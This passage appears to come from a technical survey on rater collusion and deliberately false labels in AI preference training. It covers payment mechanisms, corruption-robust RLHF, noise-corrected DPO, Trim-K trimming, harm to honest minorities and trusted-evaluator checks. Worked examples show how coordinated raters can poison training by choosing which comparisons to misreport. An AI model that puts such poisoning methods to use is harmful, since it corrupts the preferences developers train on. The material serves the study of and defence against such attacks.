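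When feedback is given as scores, even a weak outside motive leads to some exaggeration. In the mechanism of Song and colleagues, the expected penalty is lowest for an honest report and rises slowly at first as the report becomes exaggerated. Halving a small exaggeration cuts the penalty to about a quarter but only halves the benefit, so the benefit of a small enough exaggeration always exceeds the penalty.

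Other payment schemes account for what people want from the outcome. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention several for human feedback, many of which extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. VCG picks the option with the highest total reported value and charges each person for the loss their report causes the others. Someone acting alone can't gain by exaggerating, because the charge would cancel the benefit.

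Two people can defeat a payment rule that charges people only when their report changes the outcome. Suppose Ann values option A at 10, while Ben and Cleo each value option B at 1. If all three are honest, A wins by 10 to 2. If Ben and Cleo each claim to value B at 20, B wins by 40 to 10. B would still have won by 20 to 10 without either one's report, so neither of them pays anything. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments, partly because they consider them often impractical, and use their median method instead.

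### Training on labels that may be false

A developer can also accept that some labels are false and choose a training method that limits their effect. Most guarantees for such methods use a contamination model. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which an attacker sees all $m$ comparisons in the dataset and alters up to a share $\epsilon$ of them in any way, where $\epsilon$ is below one half. This covers every coalition that supplies no more than that share of the reports, whatever its goal. Because $\epsilon$ is a share of reports, not of raters, a few very active raters can use up much of it.

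Nika and colleagues study several AI agents that interact, such as self-driving cars, and learn from preferences about their joint behaviour. They measure error by how much the agents could still gain if each changed its own behaviour while the others kept to theirs. If the data cover every relevant kind of behaviour well, the error for $n$ agents is roughly of order

$$n\,\epsilon + \frac{n}{\sqrt{m}}$$

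ignoring other factors. If the data cover only the best joint behaviour and one agent's departures from it, $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ replaces $\epsilon$. With 1% of the comparisons corrupted, that changes the first term from $0.01n$ to $0.1n$. Collecting a million comparisons instead of 10,000 shrinks the second term tenfold but leaves the first as it was.

Earlier work by Debmalya Mandal and colleagues reached the $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ rate for a single AI system, while Alexander Bukharin and colleagues considered attackers who could only reverse preferences. Two of the three methods that Nika and colleagues propose are too slow to run on large problems, and the third guarantees only a weaker kind of equilibrium.

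The remaining error would affect any algorithm. Suppose that 55% of reports prefer A to B and that up to 10% of all reports may be false. Honest support for A could be anywhere from 45% to 65%. More reports would make the 55% estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow that range, so the developer couldn't be sure that most raters really prefer A.

If liars may be in the majority, the developer can't tell from the reports alone which raters are honest. Suppose 60% of raters report A and 40% report B. The 60% may be honest and the 40% lying, or the reverse. The reports are identical in both cases, so any training method produces the same model, and in one case that model follows the liars. The developer needs outside information, such as a few raters known to be honest.

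### Random errors and deliberate ones

Many robust methods assume that labels flip at random. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes one for DPO, the training method that skips the reward model. If $L(w,l)$ is the usual training loss when raters reported $w$ as better than $l$, and each label has a chance $\epsilon$ of being reversed, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L(w,l) - \epsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

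If 80% of raters prefer A in a given pair and one label in ten is flipped at random, the reported share is 74%. Subtracting the flip rate $\epsilon$ and dividing by $1-2\epsilon$ restores it to 80%. The correction also magnifies chance errors, by a factor of five when $\epsilon$ is 40%, and it fails at 50%, when the labels carry no information.

This correction does nothing against the lie in the 100-rater example. The coalition reversed 25 of the 300 picks, or one in twelve, all of them between A and C. The correction doesn't account for that concentration, so it moves every reported share away from 50% by the same factor, 1.2. That can't change which option has the most wins overall, so B stays ahead of A, and its lead grows by a fifth.

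*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls such assumptions about noise strong and possibly unrealistic. Its method belongs to a second family, which trains for the worst case among all distributions close to the observed data. These methods don't require a model of how the labels went wrong, but someone still has to choose how far from the observed data those distributions can be.

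Tests often use random flips as well. *CompassDPO* (2026) reversed 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in a public dataset about safe answers. Every method got worse as the share rose, including those with a correction like the one above. The paper's own method, which limits how much unusual comparisons can affect each training step, did best at every level. But Wu's experiments with selected comparisons suggest that a coalition could do more harm with the same number of false labels by choosing which comparisons to misreport.

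Yang, Xu and Lai's *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) addresses an attacker who chooses which labels to reverse. They assume the model scores outputs by a weighted sum of known features. Reversing a label then changes the direction of training by an amount that depends only on how different the two outputs are, so the developer can calculate it in advance. Their method, Trim-K, discards the $K$ comparisons whose reversal would do the most damage, without trying to work out which labels are false. A variant keeps these comparisons but reduces their weight.

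Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons and an attacker can reverse 100 of them. Suppose also that 100 of the comparisons have an impact of 1 each, and the rest have an impact of 0.2 each. Without trimming, the attacker can shift the average training direction by up to 0.010. If the developer discards the 100 highest-impact comparisons, the attacker can shift it by only about 0.002.

But throwing away honest data also changes the training direction, even when nobody attacks. Yang and colleagues call this change clean defense bias. Their general upper limit for it is 0.012 in this example, which is more than the change the attack could have caused. Trimming is sure to help only if the discarded comparisons would have pulled the model in nearly the same direction as the rest. In experiments on three public datasets, trimming helped most when the false labels fell on high-impact comparisons.

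The developer also has to supply $K$, a guess about the coalition's size. The guarantee doesn't apply if the guess is too low, and the developer discards more honest reports than necessary if it is too high.

### The cost to honest minorities

An honest minority can submit the same reports as a coalition, so a training method that uses only the reports can't reduce the coalition's influence without also reducing the minority's.

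A trimmed fit, which drops the reports that are least probable under the model, can remove honest minority opinions. Nika and colleagues use a similar method to estimate rewards. Suppose 100 raters report honestly, with 85 preferring A and 15 preferring B, but the developer fears that up to 10% of the reports are false and trims that share. The fit would drop ten of the 15 reports for B. Support for B would fall from 15% to less than 6%, and A's lead in fitted reward would grow from about 1.7 to 2.8. Training a chatbot on these rewards would push it more strongly toward A and away from what the minority prefers.

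Trim-K ranks comparisons by how different the two outputs are, so it doesn't single out unpopular opinions. But it could remove the comparisons that most clearly show a minority's needs. Yang and colleagues' limit on clean defense bias applies to the whole dataset, so it doesn't show whose preferences the model loses. The median method has a similar drawback, since it can override a minority with strong feelings.

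Whether to discount an unusual group depends on how likely it is to be a coalition and on the harm of each mistake. Let $c$ be the chance that the group is lying, $L$ the harm if its lies count in full, and $M$ the harm if the developer discounts honest people. Discounting the group makes sense only if

$$cL > (1-c)M$$

If one unusual group in 20 is a coalition, ignoring unusual groups is worthwhile only when a coalition's lies would do more than 19 times as much harm as ignoring an honest group. That may be true of reports that would make a model write insecure code, but it is unlikely for a disagreement about how long answers should be. Evidence about a particular group changes $c$, so detection remains useful even to a developer with a robust training method.

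### Identity checks and trusted judgements

Identity checks make it harder for one person to act as many raters. Song and colleagues recommend them because the penalty they propose disappears when one party controls every report. They also recommend keeping reports sealed so that participants can't copy each other. Weak checks add little protection. In the study of Community Notes by Selvam and colleagues, verifying an account by phone cost only about $3. Even with perfect identity checks and sealed reports, 25 real people can agree beforehand on a rule for lying and follow it.

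Comparing reports with trusted judgements gives more protection against collusion, because colluders can't raise their pay by agreeing with each other. Gao and colleagues propose a simple scheme in which a trusted evaluator checks some of a rater's reports. The developer pays for agreement with the evaluator on those reports and pays unconditionally for the rest. They prove that this scheme gives stronger incentives than a large class of peer-prediction mechanisms and needs fewer trusted judgements.

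Suppose the evaluator is right 90% of the time and checks one report in ten. A careful rater who is right 70% of the time agrees with the evaluator on 66% of the checks, while someone who follows the length rule agrees on 50%. A bonus of $2.50 for each agreement therefore makes careful work worth an average of four cents more per report, however many others follow the rule. The developer can also check only one report in 100 and pay $25 for agreement, which gives the same average incentive if raters don't mind the gamble. Using fewer checks addresses Dasgupta and Ghosh's objection that random checks are very wasteful at the scale needed.

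Colluders who recognise planted test questions could answer those honestly and lie elsewhere. The evaluator can prevent this by checking ordinary reports after raters submit them instead. Random checks can still miss lies on a narrow topic. If 100 of 10,000 reports are false, the developer has to check about 300 at random to have a 95% chance of including even one of them. A single disagreement with the evaluator is also weak evidence of lying, since honest raters in the example disagree on a third of the checks. It would be more useful to check more reports on the topics that matter most.

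On questions of taste, the evaluator's preferences become the standard. Raters who honestly disagree would lose money, and they might learn to report what the evaluator likes. If the developer chose them to represent the public, their ratings would then no longer serve that purpose.

A trusted sample of the public is a better standard in that case. If ten of the 15 raters who reported B actually supported A, honest support for B would be 5%. A random sample of about 100 people with no reason to lie is usually enough to distinguish 5% from 15%, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. If the sample confirms 15% support, the developer can leave all 15 reports in the training data.
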